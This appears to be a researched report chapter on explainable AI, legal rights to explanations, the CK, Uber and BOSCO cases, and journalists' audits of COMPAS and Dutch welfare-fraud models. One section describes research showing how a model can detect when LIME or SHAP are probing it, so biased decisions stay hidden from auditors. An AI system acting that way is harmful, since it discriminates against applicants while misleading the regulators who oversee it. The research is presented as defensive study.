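Even people who build models for a living can miss faults in the data when they use explanation tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists use one of these tools to explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed this, and only one noticed that the data included the same type of employer under several names.

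Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe the score on a chart explaining an individual prediction. This score is the same kind of number as the effects in the borrower's table. More than half did not understand it at all, and some mistook it for the prediction itself. About two-thirds still considered the model ready for use. Nearly half the respondents saw manipulated charts that made little sense. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but just as willing to deploy it.

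Respondents who had used machine learning for longer did read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But this falls well short of showing that specialists can interpret whatever ordinary readers cannot. A data scientist hired to check an organisation's lending software may still misread the explanations.

People with a technical background can also trust numbers too readily. In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), people with and without a background in AI watched three robots fetch food supplies across dangerous terrain. The robots behaved identically, but one gave reasons for its actions in plain language, one described its actions without reasons, and one displayed only the numbers behind its choices. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and the group with an AI background did so more.

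According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), people with an AI background overvalued mathematical output, while people without one took it as a sign of intelligence even when they could not follow it. A lecture by Lahaye (2024), in *Explainable AI*, quotes a participant who could not understand the numbers and therefore "deemed it to be intelligent". A borrower who reacted the same way might accept a loan refusal because she could not understand the explanation.

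Experts can also err by trusting AI too little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), novices and experts judged whether tutors had responded correctly to students, with help from an AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. The novices trusted the AI more, which made them more accurate overall but also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The experts more often rejected good advice. Following a fairly accurate system can therefore be sensible for someone judging many cases, but it doesn't help a person whose case the system gets wrong.

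### Asking an AI assistant

Many of these problems seem to call for a conversation. The borrower could ask what "default rate" means, why her district matters, and what would happen if she asked for a smaller loan. TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and three colleagues published in 2023, lets people ask a model such questions in ordinary language. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports that most participants in TalkToModel's evaluation preferred it to the alternative, and that people performed better with it.

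He and his co-authors got a less encouraging result when they asked 306 people to act as loan officers. Each participant judged ten applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a scripted chat, or an assistant powered by a large language model.

When participants had been right and the AI then gave wrong advice, the group without explanations kept the correct answer 57 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 29 per cent with the dashboard, about a quarter with the scripted chats, and 11 per cent with the language-model assistant. These percentages are rough because each participant saw few pieces of wrong advice, but the difference between 57 and 11 is too large to dismiss.

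When participants had been wrong and the AI was right, those using one version of the scripted chat accepted the correction 60 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the group without explanations. So the explanations made people more willing to defer to the AI whether or not it was right. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 67 per cent, did not differ significantly between the groups.

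Participants who talked to the language-model assistant also did worst on an objective test of which inputs mattered to the model, even though they spent the longest on the task (62 minutes on average). He et al. attribute these results to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which fluent answers leave people believing they understand a system better than they do. AI assistants have since become much more capable and would probably give more accurate answers, but if the problem is how persuasive the conversation is, a more articulate assistant could make it worse.

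A smaller, more recent experiment found neither harm nor benefit. Kruschel and colleagues asked 42 people whose jobs involved business decisions to predict bicycle rentals using a deliberately poor model. Everyone saw charts of how the model worked. Half could question an AI assistant about them, and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers. On multiple-choice questions about how the model worked, the assistant group got 50 per cent right and the other group 47 per cent. On questions about where the model went wrong, the scores were 34 and 31 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

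Both groups made better predictions than the model. This doesn't show that the explanations caused the improvement, since everybody had them, along with practice and feedback. Most people also have some idea of when others ride bicycles. The researchers don't expect a larger sample to change the result much, but 42 people are too few to rule out a useful difference between the two kinds of help. They have planned a fuller study that includes a group with no assistance.

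The assistants in these experiments could run tests on the model they were explaining. An ordinary chatbot can't test the lender's model, so it couldn't tell the borrower whether the lender's letter gave the real reason for the refusal. It could still put the letter into plain English and help her write a reply, which may help a good deal if she finds official letters difficult.

### Fair-looking explanations of unfair models

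A lender could in principle give a borrower a false reason without anyone deliberately falsifying the letter. Slack and his co-authors showed how to do this by exploiting the way LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of a person's data. The tools change facts without checking whether the combination makes sense, so many of the copies do not resemble any real applicant. A model can therefore be trained to detect when it is probably being tested.

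The method combines three pieces of software: a biased model, a harmless-looking model, and a detector that separates real applicants from artificial copies. In one demonstration, the biased model classified people as good or bad customers purely by gender, while the harmless-looking model used the size of loan payments relative to income. The combined system uses the biased model for data that looks real and the harmless-looking model for everything else. As a result, every real applicant gets the discriminatory decision, while the explanation tool receives mostly the harmless-looking model's answers.

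Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 1,000 German loan applicants and on American criminal justice and crime data, where the models decided purely by race. They report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag gender or race as important for the people in their tests.

An AI system can make biased decisions about real people while its explanations look innocent. A woman refused by such a system would be told that her payments would be too high for her income, and they might in fact be high. She could not detect the discrimination from her letter, because it doesn't show how the system treated other people. Comparing letters with one male friend would not settle much either, since the two of them would differ in many other ways. Somebody with thousands of real applications could uncover the bias quite easily by comparing the results for men and women with similar finances.

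Specialists who rely on explanations can be fooled as well. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a developer who finds bias in a model and, instead of removing it, adjusts the model until the explanations no longer reveal it, while accuracy hardly changes. A regulator given the adjusted model and its explanations cannot detect the bias without the original model or the training data, which the owner would not normally disclose. Proposed defences include *SHLIME* (2025), which aims to make explanations harder to manipulate.

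These papers show that this is possible, but they don't document any lender doing it. An organisation with something to hide could more simply withhold an explanation. Without rigging the model or the method, the lender in the invented case could send the borrower the counterfactual about her debt and leave out the one about her district.

### Using an explanation to challenge a decision

The borrower can respond to the refusal in two ways, which require different information. She can accept the decision and try to qualify next time, which researchers call recourse, or she can argue that the lender was wrong and should reverse it, which they call contestation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, observe that technical research has concentrated on recourse. Counterfactuals suit recourse because advice to pay off £4,000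 presupposes that the refusal was correct.

Freiesleben and his co-authors define a wrong decision by the lender's own standards. Suppose the lender wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above a cut-off, τ. The true chance for someone with the borrower's circumstances, x, is p(x). The lender doesn't know p(x), so it uses a model, p̂, to estimate it from the facts in its records, x̃, which may contain mistakes. The decision is wrong if p̂(x̃) and p(x) fall on opposite sides of τ. The borrower could also make the stronger complaint that she would have repaid the loan, but she can hardly prove that in advance.

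An explanation seldom shows that a borrower was wrongly refused a loan, even when it exposes a fault in the model. Suppose an attribution shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That is absurd, so she could reasonably conclude that the model is faulty. But it proves only that the model is wrong somewhere among cases like hers. If the lender corrected the fault, her own score might stay below the pass mark or even fall. Similarly, a counterfactual might show that someone almost identical to her would have got the loan. One of the two decisions may well be a mistake, but it could be the approval rather than her refusal.

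Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should change the lender's mind. The simplest is a factual error. If the borrower had already paid off a car loan and owed £6,000 instead of £10,000, her correct score would be 60 and the lender should approve her application. She could win this argument without understanding any of the weights, as long as she could see the figure the lender used. The table's column of the lender's data about her is therefore more useful here than the column of effects. An attribution that showed only that "existing debt" counted against her would conceal the mistake.

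The second kind is an important fact that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The borrower is again the person most likely to know it. The third is disagreement between equally good models. Developers' choices when building a model can produce versions that are equally accurate overall but give different results for particular people. If half of the lender's equally good candidate models would have approved her, the refusal reflects which model the lender happened to choose more than it reflects her finances.

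*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also questions how far counterfactuals help people contest decisions, and notes that scholars have paid little attention to what an explanation must do to make contestation possible. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) divides failures of contestation into five types and argues that research and regulation have concentrated on one, opacity, in which people do not know the reason for a decision. Contestation can also fail because people lack the evidence to test the reason, have nowhere to appeal, or face an appeal body that sets impossible standards or has no power to provide a remedy. The borrower who discovers the error about her car loan still needs someone willing to recalculate the score and bound to act on the result.

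Experiments provide little evidence about these later stages because they typically measure guesses, ratings and accuracy, and do not follow people with real refusals to see how many appeal and how many win. An ideal study would give some refused applicants an attribution, some a counterfactual and some a copy of the facts in their file, and count the reversals in each group. Freiesleben and his co-authors' reasoning implies that the copy of the file should lead to the most reversals where the lender has its facts wrong.

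Such a file would not help with the third kind of evidence, because only the lender can easily find out whether an equally good model would have approved the borrower. Freiesleben and his co-authors argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to such evidence, but they note that organisations often have little incentive to supply material that people could use against them.

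## What can people achieve with legal rights to explanations, data and source code?

A person acting alone can use legal rights to find and correct a wrong fact about herself, but people who wanted to know how a system works have usually needed an organisation, lawyers and several years. The refused borrower mainly needed a copy of the facts the lender had used, and European law entitles her to one. Her rights become much harder to use when she asks about the lender's model or how the lender treats everybody else.

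### Who can ask, and for what

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the most widely used of these rights.

| Right | Who can use it | What they receive | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | A copy of the data and, for automated decisions, information about the logic | Correction of errors, a complaint to a regulator, or a court claim |
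| GDPR, Article 22 | People facing a serious decision made by software alone | Usually a human review and a chance to object | A new decision, a complaint, or a court claim |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider themselves harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A complaint to a regulator |
| US adverse-action notices | People refused credit, among others | The main reasons and, if a credit report contributed, a copy of it | Correction of the report, or a lawsuit over a missing or false notice |
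| Freedom of information | In many countries, anyone | Documents that a public body already holds | An appeal to a commissioner, tribunal or court |

Anyone can ask for a copy of their data, and the first copy is free. The right to an explanation is narrower, and is certain to apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The benefit applicant might not qualify, because a caseworker looked at her score before the agency refused her. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily, which makes the condition harder for organisations to exploit. But the applicant can't easily find out how heavily her caseworker relied on the score.

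Article 22 also protects people less when a public body makes the decision. It allows software to decide alone where a contract makes this necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human review and contest the decision. In the third, the GDPR requires the law to include suitable safeguards but does not list them. A benefits agency would probably rely on such a law, so an applicant's protection would depend on the safeguards her parliament chose.

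American lenders must tell applicants about a refusal without being asked. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official commentary on the rules advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender doesn't have to explain how each one counted against her. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute any errors. The borrower could probably find an error about her car loan in the report.

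Freedom of information law usually lets people ask about a system even if it has never affected them. But it seldom covers private companies, and it gives access only to documents that exist, so a request could not have produced the missing error rate for Avola, the Dutch welfare tool. Even a successful request does not reverse a decision to refuse someone a benefit.

### The new right in the AI Act

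Article 86 of the AI Act could help people like the benefit applicant, because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in the Act. The listed uses include employment, education and access to essential services. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

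The right began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, although the EU had just postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. For the listed uses, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the delay happened because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter.

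However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right to an explanation before then. A court might well reject this argument, since lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 itself, but an applicant who asked for an explanation today could have to contest it.

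Campaign groups have identified other ways for organisations to avoid the rules. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, warns that systems marketed before December 2027 may escape the high-risk duties unless their makers substantially modify them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. If the exemption for older systems also covers Article 86, many people will have no right to an explanation of software already in use. A developer can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed category. The developer must still register the system, but the amended Act no longer requires it to give its reasons in the public entry.

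Somebody who receives a poor explanation can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published after the July 2026 amendment, reports that several countries had still not appointed the authorities they needed. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls on the EU to make organisations that refuse to explain a decision give their reasons within a fixed time. It also calls for organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked.

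MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* objects that the duty to explain applies only to the organisation using a system, not to its developer. This could be a serious problem for the benefit applicant, because an agency that bought its scoring software may not know how the software works.

### What counts as an explanation

The leading ruling on explanations under the GDPR concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused to give the contract to an Austrian woman, identified only as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that the information it had not disclosed was a trade secret.

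The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand. A federal court ruled in her favour in October 2019. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had supplied nothing more. CK went to court again, and in 2022 the Viennese judges asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the law required.

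In February 2025, the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, clearly enough for her to understand which data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, which she cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

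The judges suggested that the Viennese court might accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, and it has the limits already described.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court had recommended giving CK much more, including her data, the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores produced by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that the information could be checked. A specialist could have used this material to test whether the company's account was true, but the CJEU did not make disclosing it a general requirement. CK can insist on an explanation she can understand, but she may not get enough information to check it.

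The ruling also prevents companies from deciding for themselves what is too secret to disclose. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that countries cannot settle the question in advance. This is a real gain for people like CK, but the most revealing evidence may still go only to officials, who have a duty of secrecy and may need expert help to interpret it.

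CK did all this as an individual, though with the help of a lawyer, a regulator's order and a court-appointed expert. She also persisted for longer than most people would over a phone contract. More than five years after she first won in court, the case went back to Vienna for judges to apply the ruling.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had more at stake, because software could affect their pay or end their work. They brought their cases through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit founded by former Uber driver James Farrar. It supported members of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), and a driver in Portugal. They sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands. The appeals involved few drivers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*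 lists four in the case about dismissals, six in the data case against Uber, and three in the case against Ola.

The first rulings, in March 2021, were mixed. The Amsterdam District Court told Uber to give drivers their individual ratings in anonymised form, but it rejected the claim that Uber had suspended accounts without meaningful human oversight. According to LatestLaws, the judges also declined to order fuller disclosure about prices because the drivers had not specified which data were missing. That requirement is hard to meet for people trying to find out what data a company has. The drivers did better against Ola. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* reports that the court treated Ola's deductions from earnings as automated decisions, which gave drivers additional rights to appeal.

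In April 2021, the court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of dismissed drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber had not contested the case, so the court ruled by default, without testing the company's evidence about its systems.

The drivers won much more in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that several of the companies' practices were automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for probable fraud. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the judges considered Uber's human reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection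 rights* (2023).

Uber did not comply fully with the order. In October 2023, two and a half years after the first rulings, the District Court found that Uber still had not properly explained its decisions to dismiss two of the drivers. The court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, which gives the claimants' side, the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

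Regulators moved even more slowly. In 2020, a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority, working with CNIL, fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed those with persistently low ratings. Uber said it would appeal. Such a large fine gives other companies a strong reason to involve humans properly in dismissals, but it does not compensate the drivers.

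Drivers also wanted to know whether Uber's pricing had reduced their pay, but none could tell from their own trips alone. After the 2021 rulings, the union encouraged workers to join a group request for data through Worker Info Exchange. University of Oxford researchers later worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and Datta, 2025) found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers earned less, waited longer for jobs and faced less predictable pay, while Uber took a larger share. Other conditions could also have changed over the same period, so the study is better evidence that pay fell than that the pricing software caused all of the fall.

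In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange filed a much larger claim in Amsterdam over pay and job allocation. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports that the claim covers about 241,000 drivers across the EU and the UK and seeks damages and an order to stop the disputed practices. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* puts the claimed loss for British drivers at £5,300 a year. Uber rejects the allegations. It denies using a driver's behaviour to personalise pay offers, and it says its share of fares has stayed relatively flat, which conflicts with the Oxford findings.

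A case of this size costs far more than most drivers could pay. According to Litigation Finance Insider, the commercial funder Innsworth Capital agreed to finance it. Funders normally take a share of any award, so they need the case to produce a payment, while a driver may care most about getting a full explanation or a change to the software.

### BOSCO and the right to source code

The Spanish foundation Civio challenged a government ministry over BOSCO, the software that determines who is poor enough for a discount on electricity bills. It checks whether applicants meet the legal definition of a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer. Configuration errors in the program affected thousands of vulnerable people.

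In 2018, Civio used Spain's transparency law to request the source code, the written instructions that make up the program. Under that law, it did not need to represent a household that had been refused. The government argued that disclosure would infringe intellectual property and endanger security, and the lower courts sided with it. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to hear the foundation's appeal.

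The Supreme Court decided for Civio on 11 September 2025, seven years after the request. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judges weighed the public interest in access against the legal limits on disclosure and concluded that the state should provide the code. The ruling concerns one program, but other requesters can use its reasoning. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) contends that the ruling defeats the traditional excuses for secrecy. It proposes making algorithms used by public bodies as open as written regulations, because both determine decisions in advance.

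This argument is convincing for BOSCO, which applies legal criteria. A programmer working with a lawyer should be able to find any contradiction between its code and the law. Source code would reveal much less about a system that learns from examples, because its behaviour depends largely on numbers set during training. A group investigating such a system would also need the trained model and probably some of the data, and disclosing these raises harder questions about privacy and commercial secrecy.

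Even the BOSCO judgment settled only who could see the code, and did not decide whether any household should have received the discount. Someone still has to find a fault in the program and persuade the ministry to correct it and reconsider the people who were refused. A household refused in 2018 would have waited seven years for the judgment alone, which is too long to wait for help with an electricity bill.

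### Letters drafted by AI

AI assistants have made it much easier to write an appeal, complaint or information request, and there is some independent evidence that using them improves people's chances of success. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim analysed more than 820,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, using software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Complaints that were probably written with AI were more likely to win some relief from the company. Early users of AI may have differed from others in ways that also helped them, but the researchers found in separate experiments that AI editing made complaints more persuasive.

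Companies selling this kind of help report higher success rates. Claimable, which sells AI-written appeals against American health insurers, has reported that more than 80 per cent of its appeals succeed. In 2016 the founder of DoNotPay, an earlier chatbot service, said it had overturned 160,000 of 250,000 parking tickets. Both companies had an interest in reporting high figures, and neither figure shows how the same people would have done by writing their own letters. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, after alleging that the company never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one.

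KFF, an American health research organisation, found that insurers on the federal marketplace reversed 44 per cent of the refusals that people appealed in 2023, but people appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refusals. An assistant could therefore do a lot of good by getting more people to appeal, even if its letters were no better than the ones people write themselves. However, the additional appeals might be weaker.

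More letters also mean more work for the people who must answer them, and a request that takes a minute to generate may take an official days to answer. The GDPR lets organisations charge for or refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and British central government departments can refuse a freedom of information request if answering it would cost more than £600. If careless requests multiply, officials may apply such limits more strictly, which would hurt careful requesters too.

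An AI assistant would have helped CK very little, because the company already knew what she wanted and had been ordered to provide it. AI-drafted letters are most useful when an organisation has made an obvious mistake and is willing to correct it.

### Individuals and organised claimants

These rights help individuals mainly when the dispute is about a fact they already know, such as a borrower's debts or a benefit applicant's medical history. Getting an organisation to correct its record of such facts may well be the most common benefit of access rights, but it attracts less attention than court cases because it produces no written judgment.

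On questions about how a system works, the rights have mainly served organised claimants. Worker Info Exchange and Civio could pay for or recruit experts, continue after losing in court, and pursue an answer for longer than a single driver or household could. An organisation can also combine many people's records, which is the only practical way to discover whether a pay system has treated drivers differently. Even so, Uber withheld information after losing, and CK had to sue again to enforce her first judgment. Expertise and money help claimants win, but claimants also need a court or regulator that will keep applying pressure afterwards.

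Workers can sometimes get information without going to court. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published in March 2026, recommends that collective agreements give workers meaningful information about the algorithms that manage them, on a confidential basis if necessary. It argues that if all workers on a platform received the same information, they could understand how the company manages them and bargain over it together. People refused benefits have no employer to bargain with and seldom have a union, so they depend more on an organisation like Civio taking an interest in the software that assessed them.

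## What have journalists' audits found, and what did they require?

A few newsrooms have investigated scoring software, as Civio did with BOSCO. Their audits have measured unequal treatment that no one could have detected from their own file, and have reported it in terms most readers can follow. But the work required statistical skill and, in several cases, years of records requests. In the best-documented European cases, officials decided to stop the system, sometimes long before the journalists published.

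### A reoffending score in Florida

COMPAS is a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will offend again. In 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, investigated the scores given to black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, based the scores on 137 questions. It told ProPublica some of the factors in its formula, such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

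The reporters could test the scores without the formula by comparing them with what happened afterwards. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that Florida has strong open-records laws, and that the sheriff's office handed over scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, with about 80,000 criminal records. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4 per cent of the matches were wrong.

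COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anything above 4 as a higher-risk label. "Reoffending" meant a new arrest within two years. These are the results for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
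| Of those who reoffended, share with a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk label, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Anyone can understand the complaint ProPublica drew from these figures, that the software was too harsh on black defendants who stayed out of trouble and too lenient on white defendants who didn't.

Northpointe rejected both ProPublica's results and the way it had measured bias, arguing that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own data largely support this. A higher-risk label was right 63 per cent of the time for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, so a judge could give it roughly the same weight whatever the defendant's race.

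### How both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict with an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who got a low-risk label. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who got a higher-risk label.

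The formula can be derived by counting wrong labels. For every person who does not reoffend, there are p/(1 − p) people who do. The score correctly labels a fraction 1 − FNR of those who do as higher risk, and for each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these three terms gives the number of wrong labels for each person who does not reoffend, which is the false positive rate.

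For black defendants in Broward County, the calculation is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448, or 45 per cent. For white defendants it is 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235, or 23 per cent. Most of the gap comes from p/(1 − p), which depends on how often people in each group reoffended and not on the score.

If Northpointe had adjusted COMPAS so that both groups had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 61 per cent and a false negative rate of 37 per cent, the false positive rate would still have been about 43 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. If it had instead given both groups a false positive rate of 32 per cent and kept the false negative rate at 37 per cent, a higher-risk label would have been right about 68 per cent of the time for black defendants and 56 per cent for white defendants. Northpointe could then no longer have said that the label meant the same thing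 for everybody. As long as the base rates differ, only a perfect predictor avoids this conflict between equal PPVs and equal error rates.

The argument takes the base rates as given, but they count arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing. The exact figures are also uncertain, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important problem with the data ProPublica had assembled to study reoffending within two years. The identity doesn't depend on these particular numbers, but they may not be accurate base rates for Broward County.

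ProPublica raised a question the public could understand, and specialists then had to explain why no adjustment to the score would satisfy everyone. Researchers later proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness. They could show which definitions conflict, but not whether it is worse to detain someone who would not have reoffended or to let the same risk label mean different things for different groups. That is a political choice, which voters are as entitled to make as statisticians are. The audit also gave individual defendants little to use in court, because a group's error rate cannot show that any one person's score was wrong.

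### Rotterdam

ProPublica had studied a score from the outside, but Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, wanted to examine how one worked internally. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries for the code, trained model and training data of a system that scored people seeking public services. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam came close to providing all three.

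From 2017, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how the model turned 315 facts about each person into a score between 0 and 1. The facts included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective comments, some of them about physical appearance. The model passed each person through 500 short decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the ones before it. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 people with the highest scores each year. Some only had to show bank statements, but investigators went into other people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

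Rotterdam's first reply to the journalists contained the source code, the list of variables, evaluations of the model and a handbook for the city's data scientists. The city sent the trained model in autumn 2022, after months of negotiation. It refused, on privacy grounds, to release the training data and instead sent charts summarising each variable. When the journalists inspected the file behind the charts, they found that the city had accidentally included the actual records, without names or postcodes. They consulted privacy experts and media lawyers, and decided to keep the data until publication.

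With a working model and real records, the journalists ran controlled experiments. They made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Since nothing else differed, any gap in the scores had to come from gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be among the riskiest tenth. People with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. The journalists also interviewed more than a dozen people who had been investigated and built typical profiles from what they learned. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man.

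Those tests show that the model treated people differently because of who they were, but Braun and colleagues could not calculate the kind of error rates ProPublica had compared, because they never received the labels recording which people had broken the rules. Their strongest evidence against the model may be more basic. Age influenced the scores more than any other fact, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than choosing people at random.

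Lighthouse's audit did not stop the model, because Rotterdam had put it on hold in mid-2021, before giving the journalists the trained model. According to a WIRED story that the Pulitzer Center republished, the city did so after government-backed auditors found that some of the data risked producing biased results and that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that its own tests had also revealed bias, and that changing the variables four times had not removed it. Many accounts still credit Lighthouse's audit with stopping the model. For example, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after Lighthouse's report.

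The journalists got the city to accept their findings publicly, and they gave other governments a detailed warning. But Rotterdam declined to share details of the replacement it was designing. The city's reply was about future systems and offered nothing specific to people whose benefits it had already cut. By then the city also had an advisory council on algorithms, the Algoritmeadviesraad, which began work in August 2022. The council consisted of academic experts and had no seat for anyone on welfare.

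Van Schie and her colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have spotted the bias beforehand by examining the categories it fed into the model. Their argument is persuasive for language, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination to select people as high risk by language, and a welfare adviser could have raised that objection from the list of variables alone. But to measure the size of the effect, the journalists needed the model and the data, which took them nearly two years to obtain.

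### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam was a more interesting case for the journalists because the city had tried hard to be fair. In January 2023, Lighthouse asked the city for material on Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, and was surprised when the city complied immediately. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes eight months of testing. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Still, the arrangement gave them the error rates that Rotterdam had withheld.

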